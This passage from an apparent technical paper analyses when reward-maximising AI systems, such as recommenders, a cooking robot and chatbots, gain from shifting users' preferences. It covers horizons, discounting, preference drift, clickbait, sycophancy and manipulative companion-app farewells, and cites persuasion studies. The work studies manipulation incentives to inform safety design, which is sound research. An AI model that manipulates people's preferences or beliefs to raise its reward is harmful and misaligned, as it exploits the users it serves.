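The theorem assumes deterministic transitions, so an attempt to shift preferences cannot fail. Suppose instead that the third introduction turns half of all viewers into ballet lovers and makes the other half cancel. The average after a successful shift is still 7, so the theorem's inequality still holds. But a service that attempts the shift can expect only 3.5 per session in the long run, which is less than it would get by leaving viewers alone. If a failed attempt returned the viewer to the starting point, the service could keep trying until it succeeded.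 This would take six sessions of introductions on average instead of three, and would still yield more reward than leaving viewers alone over a long enough horizon. With random transitions, the average therefore has to be taken from the start of the attempt and include failures, because a positive probability of reaching θ_new is not enough to make the attempt worthwhile.

With that correction the result should carry over. In any finite decision process, the best total over H steps stays within a constant of a straight line in H, which is what the loop argument established for the deterministic case. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) restates a related textbook result that in a finite "unichain" process, some fixed deterministic rule achieves the best long-run average. Unichain means that under any fixed rule the process settles into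 a single group of states, wherever it starts. A model with a permanent shift isn't unichain as a whole, because under a rule that leaves people alone, they keep whichever preferences they start with, old or new. At most, the textbook result applies separately before and after the shift.

The loop argument works for any finite number of preference states, as long as transitions are deterministic and a person left alone keeps the same preferences. The best loop the system can reach among the other preference states still has to beat the best average reward available without influence. If people's preferences also change by themselves, a policy that avoids influence has to reproduce that natural drift, which makes the comparison harder.

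Later work on DR-MDPs does not appear to include either extension. Kanwal and Tran use the model to recast alignment as a control problem over how preferences develop. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites the model for extending the analysis of preference shifts from recommender systems to reinforcement learning in general. The most similar paper is *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), which also has a finite set of user types and focuses on a discount factor. But that discount factor belongs to the user, who decides whether to engage with each recommendation, and the paper studies how far ahead users must look to align the algorithm with their own interests.

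## Slow shifts and fading gains: why horizon and discounting give different answers

For Bob, a fixed horizon and a discount factor give the same break-even point, 2.22 steps, but they give different break-even points when shifts are slower or gains vary.

### Shifts that take several steps

Suppose it takes k steps to change the person. Each of those steps loses c compared with leaving the person alone, and each later step gains g. Over H steps, the system loses kc and then gains g a total of H − k times, so influence pays when

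$$(H-k)\,g > kc, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad H > k\left(1 + \frac{c}{g}\right)$$

In an endless interaction with discount factor γ, the losses add up to $c(1-\gamma^k)/(1-\gamma)$ and the gains to $g\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$. Influence then pays when

$$\gamma^k > \frac{c}{c+g}$$

With Bob's scores divided by ten, doing nothing earns 1 per step, and influence earns −10 per step during the change and 10 per step afterwards, so c = 11 and g = 9. The thresholds in this table follow from the two formulas.

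| Steps needed for the shift | Shortest H | γ above | Average length at that γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.55 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.74 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.82 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 12 | 0.89 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 23 | 0.94 | 17.2 |

A slower shift here both delays the gain and loses more reward in total. If the total loss stays at 11 but is spread over two steps, the shortest horizon is 4 and the discount factor must exceed 0.62, so delay matters on its own. If the shift loses no reward, influence increases the AI's return at every discount factor above zero, however slow the shift, but a fixed horizon must still be longer than k.

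The calculation includes only the steps that remain. With γ = 0.6, a system would not start a two-step shift, because 0.6 is below 0.74. If the person were already halfway through, the system would complete the shift, because 0.6 is above 0.55. A system that would never begin to change someone may therefore complete a change that a friend or another service began.

### Discounting as an average over horizons

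The last column of the table grows more slowly than the second. A two-step shift needs five steps if the length is fixed, but an average of 3.9 if the length is random.

To see why, write m(H) for the margin of influence over H steps: the total from influencing the person minus the total from leaving them alone. For any two plans that don't depend on when the interaction ends, the discounted margin is

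$$\sum_{H=1}^{\infty} (1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{H-1}\, m(H)$$

The weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{H-1}$ add up to 1 and are the probabilities that an interaction lasts exactly H steps if it continues with probability γ after each step. Discounting therefore averages over all horizons, giving shorter horizons more weight.

At γ = 0.75, the average interaction lasts four steps. If the shift takes two steps, influence earns −10 − 10 + 10 + 10 = 0 over exactly four steps, while doing nothing earns 4. With discounting, influence earns 5 and doing nothing still earns 4. Influence trails doing nothing by at most 22 when an interaction ends early, but its lead can grow without limit in a long one, and these large leads raise its average above that of doing nothing. When the shift takes a single step, the difference between the two changes by the same amount with each extra step of interaction. The average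 difference then equals the difference at the average length, which is why Bob's two thresholds match.

### A gain that fades

The long interactions can also count against influence. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, the system again earns −10 for each of two steps while changing the person, but the changed person then gives 9, 8, 7 and so on, one point less each time and eventually below zero. Doing nothing earns 1 per step. The first action also binds the system, which must repeat it until the episode ends. (A table in the same appendix gives slightly different scores. The numbers here follow the worked calculation in the text.)

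For H of at least 2, the total from influence is

$$-20 + \sum_{t=2}^{H-1}(11-t) = -\tfrac12 H^2 + \tfrac{23}{2}H - 41$$

Doing nothing earns H points, and subtracting these leaves a margin of $-\tfrac12 H^2 + \tfrac{21}{2}H - 41$, which is positive when H is between about 5.2 and 15.8.

| Horizon H | Influence | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | 1 |
| 3 | −11 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
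| 10 | 24 | 10 |
| 15 | 19 | 15 |
| 16 | 15 | 16 |
| 20 | −11 | 20 |

At a horizon of H = 1, the system cannot change the person. From H = 2 to 5 it can, but it gets less reward by doing so. Influence is optimal from H = 6 to 15 and suboptimal again from H = 16 onwards. The paper counts the shift as possible at H = 2 because the person has changed by the end of the episode. Under the paper's own definition of influence, which covers only the person's preferences at the start of each step, the shift becomes possible at H = 3. Influence is optimal over the same range either way.

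Now let the same interaction run for ever with discounting, a case that the paper does not work out. The margin becomes

$$\frac{-11 + 11\gamma + 19\gamma^2 - 20\gamma^3}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The numerator is negative for every γ between 0 and 1. It comes closest to zero near γ = 0.85, where it is about −0.2. Influence is therefore not optimal at any discount factor, although it is optimal at ten fixed horizons. Influence trails doing nothing by the least near γ = 0.8, where the gap is about 7 points (−2 versus 5).

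Influence wins only over horizons of 6 to 15 steps, and no discount factor can put all its weight on them. The most it can put there is about 38 per cent, at γ ≈ 0.9, where the average length is ten steps. Over exactly ten steps influence is 14 points ahead, but with discounting at γ = 0.9 it is 29 points behind. About a fifth of the weight lies on interactions of more than 15 steps, and influence loses some of these by a wide margin. Over 30 steps, for example, it is 176 points behind.

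A fading gain can still make influence optimal under discounting. If the changed person's scores started at 12 instead of 9 and fell at the same rate, influence would be optimal only for fixed horizons from 5 to 22 and only for discount factors between about 0.77 and 0.89. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a small decision problem with the same pattern, in which one branch is best at very low and very high discount factors and the other is best in between.

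The binding first action matters a great deal in this example, because a system that could postpone the shift would never need to let the gain run out. Over 20 steps, it could leave the person alone for ten and influence them for the last ten, earning 10 + 24 = 34, compared with 20 for doing nothing. Influence would then stay optimal at every horizon from 6 onwards. Postponing doesn't help in the endless discounted version, because waiting a step only multiplies the same loss by γ.

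Influence would do better in both versions if the system could return the person to their old preferences, without losing any reward, once their score had fallen to 1. At long fixed horizons, influence would keep its lead of 14 points, and with discounting, it would be optimal for γ above about 0.87. So the claim that a long enough horizon makes influence suboptimal when its gain fades depends on the system being unable to reverse the influence or delay it.

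### A choice that alternates for ever

Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which lengthening the horizon never settles the matter. The system makes one real choice, at the first step. If it influences the person, it earns 1 at that step and 1 at every step afterwards. If it leaves the person alone, it earns a small first reward δ, between 0 and 1, and then 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, as the world moves back and forth between two states. (The paper writes ε for δ. It also lists the reward of 1 after the shift under the old preferences, although the person has the new ones by then.)

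| Horizon H | Influence | Leave alone | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | δ | Influence |
| 2 | 2 | 2 + δ | Leave alone |
| 3 | 3 | 2 + δ | Influence |
| 4 | 4 | 4 + δ | Leave alone |

The margin is 1 − δ at every odd horizon and −δ at every even one, so a system that plans 101 steps ahead influences the person, but one that plans 100 or 102 steps ahead does not.

The theorem about permanent shifts doesn't apply here because it requires a strict difference in long-run averages, and both plans average 1 per step. If the influenced person's score were 1.01 instead of 1, the alternation would eventually stop, because the lead from influence would grow by 0.01 points per step until it was too large for an even horizon to erase.

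Discounting removes the alternation without any change to the scores. Influence is worth 1/(1 − γ) and leaving the person alone is worth δ + 2γ/(1 − γ²). The difference simplifies to

$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma} - \delta$$

The total weight on odd horizons is 1/(1 + γ). Influence is optimal when this weight exceeds δ, which happens when γ is below 1/δ − 1. If δ is at most one half, this threshold is at least 1, so influence is optimal at every discount factor. If δ is larger, the best plan switches once as γ increases. With δ = 0.8, for example, influence is optimal up to γ = 0.25, and leaving the person alone is optimal above it.

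A system can have both a discount factor and a last step. With δ = 0.8 and γ = 0.9, influence is then optimal only at horizons of 1, 3 and 5. At exactly γ = 0.25, where the two plans tie over an endless run, the alternation continues however long the horizon. This fits the turnpike theorem for discounted problems. When the end is far enough away, the best action is one that is also optimal in the endless problem, and only the closing steps follow a different pattern. *Turnpikes and Random Walk* (2021) adds that when several actions tie in the endless problem, some of them may not be the best first step at every long horizon. Perpetual switching in the alternating example therefore requires a tie. The plans tie without discounting because their averages are equal, but with discounting they tie at only one value of γ.

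### Discount factors close to 1

In the alternating example, the optimal policy stops changing once γ is close enough to 1. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal at every discount factor above some number less than 1. In *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, Blackwell (1962) studied the undiscounted problem as the limit of discounted ones and proved that every finite model has such a policy.

In a deterministic model the reason is easy to see. A rule that always does the same thing in the same state leads along some path into a loop. If the path has p steps and the loop has q steps, the discounted total is

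$$A(\gamma) + \frac{\gamma^p B(\gamma)}{1-\gamma^q}$$

where A and B are polynomials containing the rewards from the path and from one round of the loop. The difference between two such totals is a ratio of polynomials, so it is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many values of γ. A finite model has finitely many fixed rules. There is therefore a last value of γ at which any two of them trade places, and the ranking cannot change beyond it. As *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) puts the general result, the discount factors from 0 up to 1 divide into a finite number of segments, each with its own optimal fixed rule.

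The streaming service has three such segments. The discounted totals for its candidate plans are:

- finale at once, with no reward afterwards: 10
- ordinary episodes for ever: 4/(1 − γ)
- three introductions to ballet, then ballet for ever: 7γ³/(1 − γ)

Showing the finale at once is best when γ is below 0.6, showing ordinary episodes is best between 0.6 and about 0.83, and changing the viewer is best above 0.83. The upper threshold comes from the k-step rule with k = 3, c = 4 and g = 3, which requires γ³ > 4/7. The finale affected the fixed-horizon threshold, but it doesn't affect this one because an endless run has no last session to save it for.

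The theorem about permanent shifts has a discounted counterpart. If the best average reward after the shift is strictly higher than the best without it, every optimal policy influences the person once γ is above some threshold less than 1. The proof is shorter than the one for horizons. As γ approaches 1, a fixed rule's discounted total multiplied by 1 − γ approaches its average reward, so the rule that makes the shift beats any given rule that doesn't once γ passes some threshold. In an endless discounted problem, no plan that varies with time can do better than the best fixed rule. There are finitely many fixed rules, so the largest of the rules' thresholds works for all of them. The gap in the published proof for horizons therefore doesn't arise here.

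An influence incentive exists only if every optimal policy influences the person, so knowing that one Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal for discount factors near 1 isn't enough to establish one. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) defines a Blackwell discount factor above which every optimal policy is also Blackwell optimal, and proves that one exists in any finite model.

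The discount factor above which the optimal policy stops changing can be extremely close to 1. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, measure closeness by 1/(1 − γ), the average length of an episode when γ is the chance of continuing after each step. They cite models with n states and random transitions in which the threshold corresponds to an average length of the order of $2^{n/3}$. Even without randomness, this length can grow faster than any fixed power of n. A designer who knows that such a threshold exists may therefore know very little about which policy is optimal at a discount factor of 0.99.

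Blackwell optimality is a stronger condition than the theorem needs. It ranks plans by their early rewards when their averages are equal, as in the alternating example, where both plans are best on average but only one is Blackwell optimal. The theorem shows that the system influences the person as long as the optimal policy has the best average. For deterministic models with whole-number rewards, Allamigeon and colleagues cite an earlier bound that guarantees the best average once 1/(1 − γ) exceeds 8Wn³, where W is the largest reward in absolute value and n is the number of states. The streaming service has four world states, two preference states and a top score of 10, so the bound is 8 × 10 × 8³ = 40,960 sessions, while the actual threshold is about 5.9. The bound is so much higher because it has to cover every model of that size, including those in which the two averages barely differ.

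### When a different discount factor changes the best plan

Some environments have only one segment, meaning that changing the discount factor γ never changes the best plan, whatever the rewards are. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, works out which deterministic environments have this property when rewards depend on states rather than actions. He asks whether any assignment of rewards could make the best first action change with γ.

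Call the starting state $s_0$. The first action changes with γ for some assignment of rewards exactly when three states satisfy the following conditions.

1. The agent can move from $s_0$ to either $s_1$ or $s_1'$ in one step.
2. It can move from $s_1'$ to $s_2'$ in one step, but not from $s_1$ to $s_2'$.
3. Either it cannot move directly from $s_0$ to $s_2'$, or it can neither stay in $s_1$ nor move from $s_1$ to $s_1'$.

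Informally, Turner requires that the environment allow a choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. Condition 3 excludes cases where the choice is only apparent. Suppose the agent could go straight from $s_0$ to $s_2'$ and could also stay in $s_1$. If $s_1'$ gave less reward than $s_1$ and the path through $s_1'$ were still worth taking, its advantage would have to come from $s_2'$ onwards. The agent would do better to skip $s_1'$ and go directly to $s_2'$.

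Applying this to Bob takes care because his scores depend on both his preference state and the system's action. If they depended only on the preference state he moved into, the best plan would be the same for every γ, whatever the scores were. Bob can move from either preference state to either one in a single step, so no state is reachable from only one of them, and condition 2 fails. The system would immediately put him in the higher-scoring state.

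We can include the actions by treating each kind of step as its own state. From the start, the system can either do nothing to natural Bob, for a reward of 10, or show him the content, for −100. Only after showing him the content can it show the content to influenced Bob, for 100. These three steps correspond to $s_1$, $s_1'$ and $s_2'$, and all the conditions hold. The discount factor matters because the system must take the negative reward before it can get the best one.

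The theorem says that some set of rewards could make the best plan in an environment depend on γ, but a particular person's scores may never do so. Turner suggests that the vast majority of deterministic environments meet the theorem's conditions. He also conjectures that if the best plan depends on γ for one set of rewards, it does so for almost all of them. A variant of Bob's case contradicts the conjecture. In this variant, natural Bob gives 10 to being left alone and −5 to the content, while influenced Bob gives them 5 and 0. Doing nothing is the only optimal policy at every discount factor, and it remains so if all four scores change a little. Even when an environment allows a detour that gives up some reward along the way, whether taking it is ever optimal depends on the person's scores.

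Turner also shows that, in a model with |S| states, the ranking of two fixed policies can reverse at most 2|S| − 1 times as γ goes from 0 to 1. The alternating example shows that no such limit exists for horizons. The set of optimal policies also stops changing as γ approaches 0 and as it approaches 1, and *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses this fact to define optimal policies at those limits.

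### The possible sequences as the horizon grows

Carroll and colleagues classify each kind of influence by how its status changes as the horizon H increases from 1. At each horizon, the influence is either impossible, possible but worse than the best alternative, or optimal. They count ties as optimal, so being optimal does not by itself establish an influence incentive. Once the system has enough steps to bring the influence about, adding more never makes it impossible again. Any impossible phase therefore comes first, followed by some sequence of "worse" and "optimal" phases.

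| Once influence is possible | What produces it |
|---|---|
| Always worse | The changed person gives low scores to everything |
| Always optimal | The shift costs nothing and the gain lasts |
| Worse, then optimal | An early loss and a lasting gain, as with Bob |
| Optimal, then worse | An immediate gain and a later loss, as with clickbait |
| Worse, optimal, worse | An early loss and a gain that fades |
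| Optimal, worse, optimal | A quick bonus, then a setback, then a lasting gain |

Any of these can follow an impossible phase. Carroll and colleagues expect many kinds of influence to go from impossible to worse to optimal, as in the ballet lover's case. They think sequences of more than four phases are very unlikely except in examples built to produce them.

The paper's list of sequences with up to four phases is meant to be complete, but it has twelve entries and there are fifteen such sequences. The three missing ones all start with influence that is possible from the first step. They are "optimal, worse, optimal" and the two sequences that alternate through four phases. The first occurs, for example, if doing nothing earns 1 per step, while influence earns 2, then −2, then 2 at every later step. Influence is then ahead at H = 1, behind at 2 and 3, level at 4 and ahead from 5 onwards.

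The classification helps explain why earlier researchers gave opposite advice about horizons. Some recommended keeping systems short-sighted so that they would have no reason to influence people. They had in mind influence that is impossible within a short horizon or would lose more reward than it gained in that time. Others pointed out that a longer horizon can remove an incentive to influence people, because they were considering influence that reduces reward only later.

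Discount factors need a simpler classification, with no impossible phase, because in an endless interaction a reachable shift is possible at every γ above zero. In a finite model, the sequence also has to end. Lowering γ can make a slow shift unattractive, but it never puts the shift out of the system's reach, as a short enough episode does.

A system has only one horizon, but the different ways it can influence people can be optimal at different horizons. If one kind of influence is optimal at horizons of up to eight steps and another at horizons of six steps or more, every horizon makes at least one of them optimal. Carroll and colleagues sketch a recommender with this problem: a longer horizon removes the incentive to use clickbait, but gives the system enough time to increase its reward by encouraging addiction.

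## Preferences that change gradually or drift back

Unlike Bob in Carroll and colleagues' example, real people may go back to their old preferences whatever the system does, because they lose interest, talk to friends or forget what persuaded them. The system then has less time to make up for the reward it lost by changing their preferences.

### A chance of returning at every step

Suppose one showing still turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist by the next step. After that step, and after each further step he spends influenced, he returns to his natural state with probability p, even if the content continues. From then on the system leaves him alone. It loses c = 110 at the first step and gains g = 90 at each step that Bob spends influenced. He is certain to be influenced at the step after the showing. The chance that he still is one step later is 1 − p, then (1 − p)², and so on. In an endless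 interaction, the expected advantage over doing nothing is

$$-c + g\gamma\left[1 + \gamma(1-p) + \gamma^2(1-p)^2 + \cdots\right] = -c + \frac{g\gamma}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

This is positive when gγ > c − cγ(1 − p), so influence pays when

$$\gamma > \frac{c}{g + c(1-p)}$$

With p = 0, this is the earlier one-step rule. With p above zero, Bob stays influenced for 1/p steps on average, so the expected total gain can't exceed g/p. Once p reaches g/c, that limit is no higher than the cost, so influence isn't worthwhile at any discount factor below 1. For Bob, g/c is 90/110, or about 0.82.

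| p | Average steps influenced | Limit on total gain | γ above | Shortest undiscounted H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | no limit | 0.55 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 900 | 0.58 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 360 | 0.64 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 180 | 0.76 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 1.33 | 120 | 0.94 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 112.5 | 0.98 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 100 | never | never |

The shortest horizon that creates an incentive to influence Bob barely changes as p rises, until the incentive disappears. Over three steps the expected gain is 90 + 90(1 − p), which exceeds the loss of 110 for any p below about 0.78, because two influenced steps at 90 each more than make up for the loss. If influenced Bob gave the content only 20, the gain per step, g, would be 10 and the limit on p would fall to 0.09, so the new preferences would have to last more than 11 steps on average.

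If g is larger than c, the incentive to influence Bob remains even when his preferences are certain to drift back (p = 1). For example, if natural Bob gives the content −45 instead of −100, the loss is 55, and a single influenced step more than makes up for it for any γ above 0.61.

The result also depends on when Bob can first change back. If he could do so before his first influenced step, the expected total gain would be at most g(1 − p)/p, and influence would no longer increase the expected total reward once p reached g/(c + g), or 0.45.

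The expected sum is the same if Bob drifts back gradually, with the gain shrinking by a fraction p at each step, instead of switching back all at once. This gain never falls below zero, unlike the fading gain in the previous section, so a longer horizon can't turn the total into a loss.

### Shifting the person again after each return

A system that loses its influence over Bob can show him the content again. One might expect this to make influence worthwhile in more cases, but it doesn't. Write V for the expected advantage of a single shift and W for the advantage of shifting Bob again after every return. The second plan earns V and then, when Bob returns, faces the situation it started with. Therefore

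$$W = V + D\,W, \qquad D = \frac{\gamma^2 p}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

where D is the average discount on rewards that begin at Bob's first return. D is less than 1, so W = V/(1 − D) has the same sign as V. If one shift doesn't pay, neither does a series of them, and the threshold for γ stays the same.

At p = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, a single shift is worth about 37 points, while repeated shifts are worth about 141. Each round consists of one unwanted showing followed by 1/p influenced steps on average. At p = 0.5, Bob spends two thirds of his time influenced, and in the long run influencing him earns about 23 points more per step than doing nothing. At p = 0.8, the advantage is only about 1 point per step, but Bob still spends more than half his time influenced, and natural Bob rates 44 per cent of all steps at −100. Preferences that fade quickly can therefore make things worse for Bob, because the system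 keeps repeating the showing he dislikes.

### A cooking game in which habits become tastes

Preferences may also change a little with each action. Carroll and colleagues describe such a case in a variant of *Overcooked*, a video game in which players cook together. A person and a robot make soup by putting three onions in a pot and then using a plate to carry the finished soup to the counter. The person cares about the team's score, which rises by 25 for each dish, and also has a taste for one of the two jobs:

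$$R_\theta = \Delta\text{score} + \theta \cdot [\text{onion delivered}] + (1-\theta)\cdot[\text{plate delivered}]$$

Each bracket is 1 if the delivery happens and 0 if it doesn't. The person enjoys only delivering plates at θ = 0 and only delivering onions at θ = 1. Doing a job makes them like it more. Delivering an onion moves θ halfway to 1, and delivering a plate halves θ. Carroll and colleagues don't simulate the game, so the totals below are calculated from their formulas, assuming that the person does one job and the robot does the other.

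A dish takes three onions and one plate, so someone who loves onions gets 25 + 3 = 28 points from a dish, and someone who loves plates gets 25 + 1 = 26. This two-point difference is the robot's only reason to change the person's taste.

To do so, the robot blocks the plates. A person at θ = 0 gets nothing from standing idle, while delivering onions helps complete a dish worth 25 points, so they eventually start delivering onions. The first onion gives them no enjoyment and moves θ to 0.5. The second gives 0.5 points and moves θ to 0.75, and the third gives 0.75 points and moves θ to 0.875. Enjoyment from the first dish is therefore 1.25 points, more than the 1 point from delivering a plate. The second dish gives roughly 2.78 points of enjoyment and the third roughly 2.97.

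The robot doesn't need to block the plates for long. Over a whole dish, onions are worth 3θ to the person and the plate is worth 1 − θ, so they prefer the onion job once θ is above 0.25, and one onion is enough to raise it that far. The change is just as easy to undo, because a single plate lowers an onion-lover's θ from nearly 1 to about 0.5. The new taste lasts because the person now chooses onions.

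If every dish were scored by the person's initial preferences, the robot would instead have an incentive to keep those preferences from changing. It would stop someone who prefers plates from delivering even one onion, in case they came to like it.

Carroll and colleagues assume that speed doesn't affect the reward, so the robot loses nothing by waiting for the person to give in. Even if the person's taste went back to 0 after every dish, blocking would still earn more, because onions would earn 1.25 points each time and the plate only 1. But if the standoff means the team delivers one fewer dish, it loses 25 points, the enjoyment of delivering that plate, and the 2 points missed while θ climbs. The robot recovers 2 points with each later dish, so it breaks even after 14 dishes and is ahead after 15. If the taste can also lapse, and each new standoff loses another dish, blocking is worthwhile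 only when the chance of a lapse is below about 7 per cent per dish.

### Opinions with an anchor

In the cooking game, θ moves only when the person does something. Other models add a constant pull towards where the person began. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) includes hedonic adaptation, the tendency to get used to good and bad things, and in its simulations of recommender users this biases preferences back towards the initial ones. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, give each user an inner belief that acts as an anchor. For one user and one topic, their equation reduces to

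$$\dot{x} = -a(x - x^\circ) + (u - x)$$

where x is the user's opinion, x° the inner belief, u the stance the system recommends and a the strength of the anchor. If the system merely matches the current opinion, the second term vanishes and x returns to x° at rate a. Over a step of length Δ, the opinion covers a fraction 1 − e^(−aΔ) of the way back, which corresponds to p.

If the system instead recommends the same stance u forever and the inner belief is 0, the opinion settles at u/(1 + a). Suppose engagement adds wxu to the reward and recommending a stance subtracts eu². The reward per unit of time is then wu²/(1 + a) − eu², which is positive only if 1 + a is less than w/e. A strong enough anchor therefore removes the incentive to push, much as a high enough p does for Bob. With a weaker anchor, doubling u quadruples the reward, so a more extreme recommendation is always better. This calculation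 leaves out Mariano and Frasca's penalties for polarisation and for moving users away from their undisturbed opinions. They show that when these penalties are too weak, the full model can also have no attainable optimum, or can produce opinions that grow without limit despite the anchor.

### How long measured changes last

Experiments on AI persuasion give some idea of realistic values of p. They measure attitudes and beliefs rather than reward functions, but θ covers both.

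*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. Participants discussed British policy issues with an AI or a human persuader, and 2,782 of them rated their attitudes again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. If people had returned at a constant rate over the median of ten months, p would be about 0.17 per month. But *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that only 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. That implies a p of about 0.6, which would leave almost nothing after ten months. The two experiments used different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the change fades early and the rest fades slowly.

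*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) found the same slowing within a single experiment. It reanalysed data on 375 people, some of whom had talked to an AI that corrected a misconception about psychology. Compared with a neutral chat, this conversation lowered belief in the misconception by 36.6 points on a 100-point scale immediately afterwards, 29.6 after ten days and 20.8 after two months. The effect shrank by about 2 per cent a day over the first ten days and 0.7 per cent a day after that.

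About 62 per cent of that narrowing came from people whom nobody had corrected, rather than from people going back to their old beliefs. Over the two months, the neutral group's belief fell by 9.8 points, while the corrected group's rose by 6.0. Some of the neutral group's fall may be a statistical artefact, since the researchers had picked each person's most strongly held misconception. Treating the whole narrowing as a return would overstate p. The whole narrowing would still matter for the incentive, though, because g is measured against leaving the person alone, and it shrinks whether the influenced person moves back or the uninfluenced one catches up.

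Whether a change lasts a week or two depends heavily on the subject. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats felt warmer towards Republicans after five minutes with a chatbot, but most of the effect had gone within a week. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues found no fading of altered moral judgements after 14 to 16 days. They describe the effect as growing, but the ratings at the two times did not differ significantly, and only 47 people returned for the follow-up. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) reports that a shift towards judging acts by duties partly faded, while a shift towards judging them by consequences held.

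A study may also detect no decay even when a good deal has occurred. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), the effect was 0.187 both immediately and after 14 days. The 95 per cent interval for the loss runs up to 0.091, so the data are compatible with any p from zero to nearly one half per fortnight.

How these figures apply to Bob depends on the length of a step. A p of 0.6 per month is about 0.03 per day. Bob's threshold for γ rises from 0.55 to only 0.56 if the system meets him daily, but to 0.82 if it meets him monthly. A system in frequent contact can also renew the change before it fades, but none of these follow-ups tested this.

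A small lasting influence matters more than the early fading. Suppose 14 per cent of people stay influenced for good, roughly the share of the AI's effect that Hackenburg and colleagues still found at follow-up, and everyone else returns after one step. The expected gain is then 90 at the first step and 12.6 at every later one, so the total grows without limit. Influencing people is optimal for γ above about 0.79, whereas it would never be optimal if everyone returned. Nobody knows whether the effect that remained in the experiment was permanent or slow to fade.

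Behaviour may drift back more completely than attitudes do. In another experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, an AI led people to give a charity 21 percentage points more of a £1 bonus, but about four and a half months later the researchers could detect no effect on a new donation decision. A system rewarded for what people do, such as clicking or buying, gains nothing from a changed opinion that no longer affects behaviour.

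People can also change their surroundings in ways that sustain a new preference. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026) randomly assigned American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Among users who had been on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. Among those already on the algorithm, switching it off had no comparable effect. According to the researchers, the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, whom they continue to follow when it is off. In a DR-MDP, the followed accounts belong to the world state s, and they can keep p low without further action by the system. The evidence for this is indirect, because the researchers did not switch the algorithm off again for the users whose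 views had just shifted.

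## Clickbait: shifts that pay at once

Bob's system, the ballet service and the kitchen robot were all rewarded for changing someone only after a delay, and most of them lost reward first. Having a system look only one step ahead removes the incentive for such changes, but it doesn't protect against changes that bring reward at once and a loss later.

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a recommender shows a reader either ordinary news or clickbait. The reader enjoys clickbait more at first, but it leaves them disillusioned with the recommendations, and their later scores are lower. Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as inaction. The following scores are invented to fit that description.

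| Reader's preference state | Ordinary news | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5 | 8 |
| Disillusioned | 1 | 0 |

With a normal reader, clickbait earns 8 points per session and news earns 5, so a recommender with a horizon of one session shows clickbait. This gains 3 points, but news shown to the disillusioned reader in later sessions earns 1 instead of 5. If the disillusionment is permanent, one session of clickbait followed by nine of news earns 8 + 9 × 1 = 17, compared with 50 for ten sessions of news. If one session of news restores the reader's trust, alternating between clickbait and news averages 4.5 per session, still below the 5 from news alone.

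The paper is inconsistent about what the one-step recommender does next. According to the example's caption, it chooses clickbait every time, but in the tables of best policies it gives news to a disillusioned reader, as it would with the scores above.

In an endless interaction with discount factor γ, permanent disillusionment makes news the better choice when 4γ/(1 − γ) > 3, which means γ above 3/7, or about 0.43. If trust returns after one session of news, γ must exceed 3/4. The sooner trust returns, the higher γ must be, and a longer horizon removes clickbait only if the later loss is bigger than the early gain. If the normal reader gave clickbait 10 instead of 8, and still recovered after one session, alternating clickbait and news would average 5.5 and beat plain news at every discount factor.

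Influence within a single step can also be sophisticated. Carroll and colleagues point to sycophancy in language models trained on human ratings. One can view this training as optimizing the reward for a single response. A model may infer what a user believes and shape its answer to win approval, without considering anything that happens after the rating.

### Why clickbait returns on the last step

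Suppose the interaction lasts H sessions and the system adds up real-time reward without discounting. With a normal reader, the system gets the most reward by showing news until the last session and then clickbait, for a total of 5(H − 1) + 8 = 5H + 3. The reader becomes disillusioned only after the final score, so this doesn't reduce the total. Carroll and colleagues list this policy in their table and rate it as acceptable.

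That rating is reasonable if the reader leaves for good after a long run of news. It is harder to defend if the "last" session is only the end of an accounting period. If a service optimises each week separately, it has a reason to show clickbait every Sunday, because the reader's disappointment on Monday lowers only the next week's total.

This effect disappears if the interaction ends at random and the system can't predict which session will be the last. If the interaction continues with probability γ after each session, the thresholds of 0.43 and 0.75 apply, and above them the system shows news every time.

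Users often signal that they are about to end a conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examines the messages that companion apps send when users try to leave, to test whether manipulative farewells keep them there longer. The researchers considered curiosity, guilt, anger and enjoyment as possible reasons for staying, and expected defensive engagement to be short-lived. For a system rewarded for session length, a goodbye is an obvious place for the clickbait pattern, because any annoyance the manipulation causes will mostly affect later sessions.

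### A change that the definition misses

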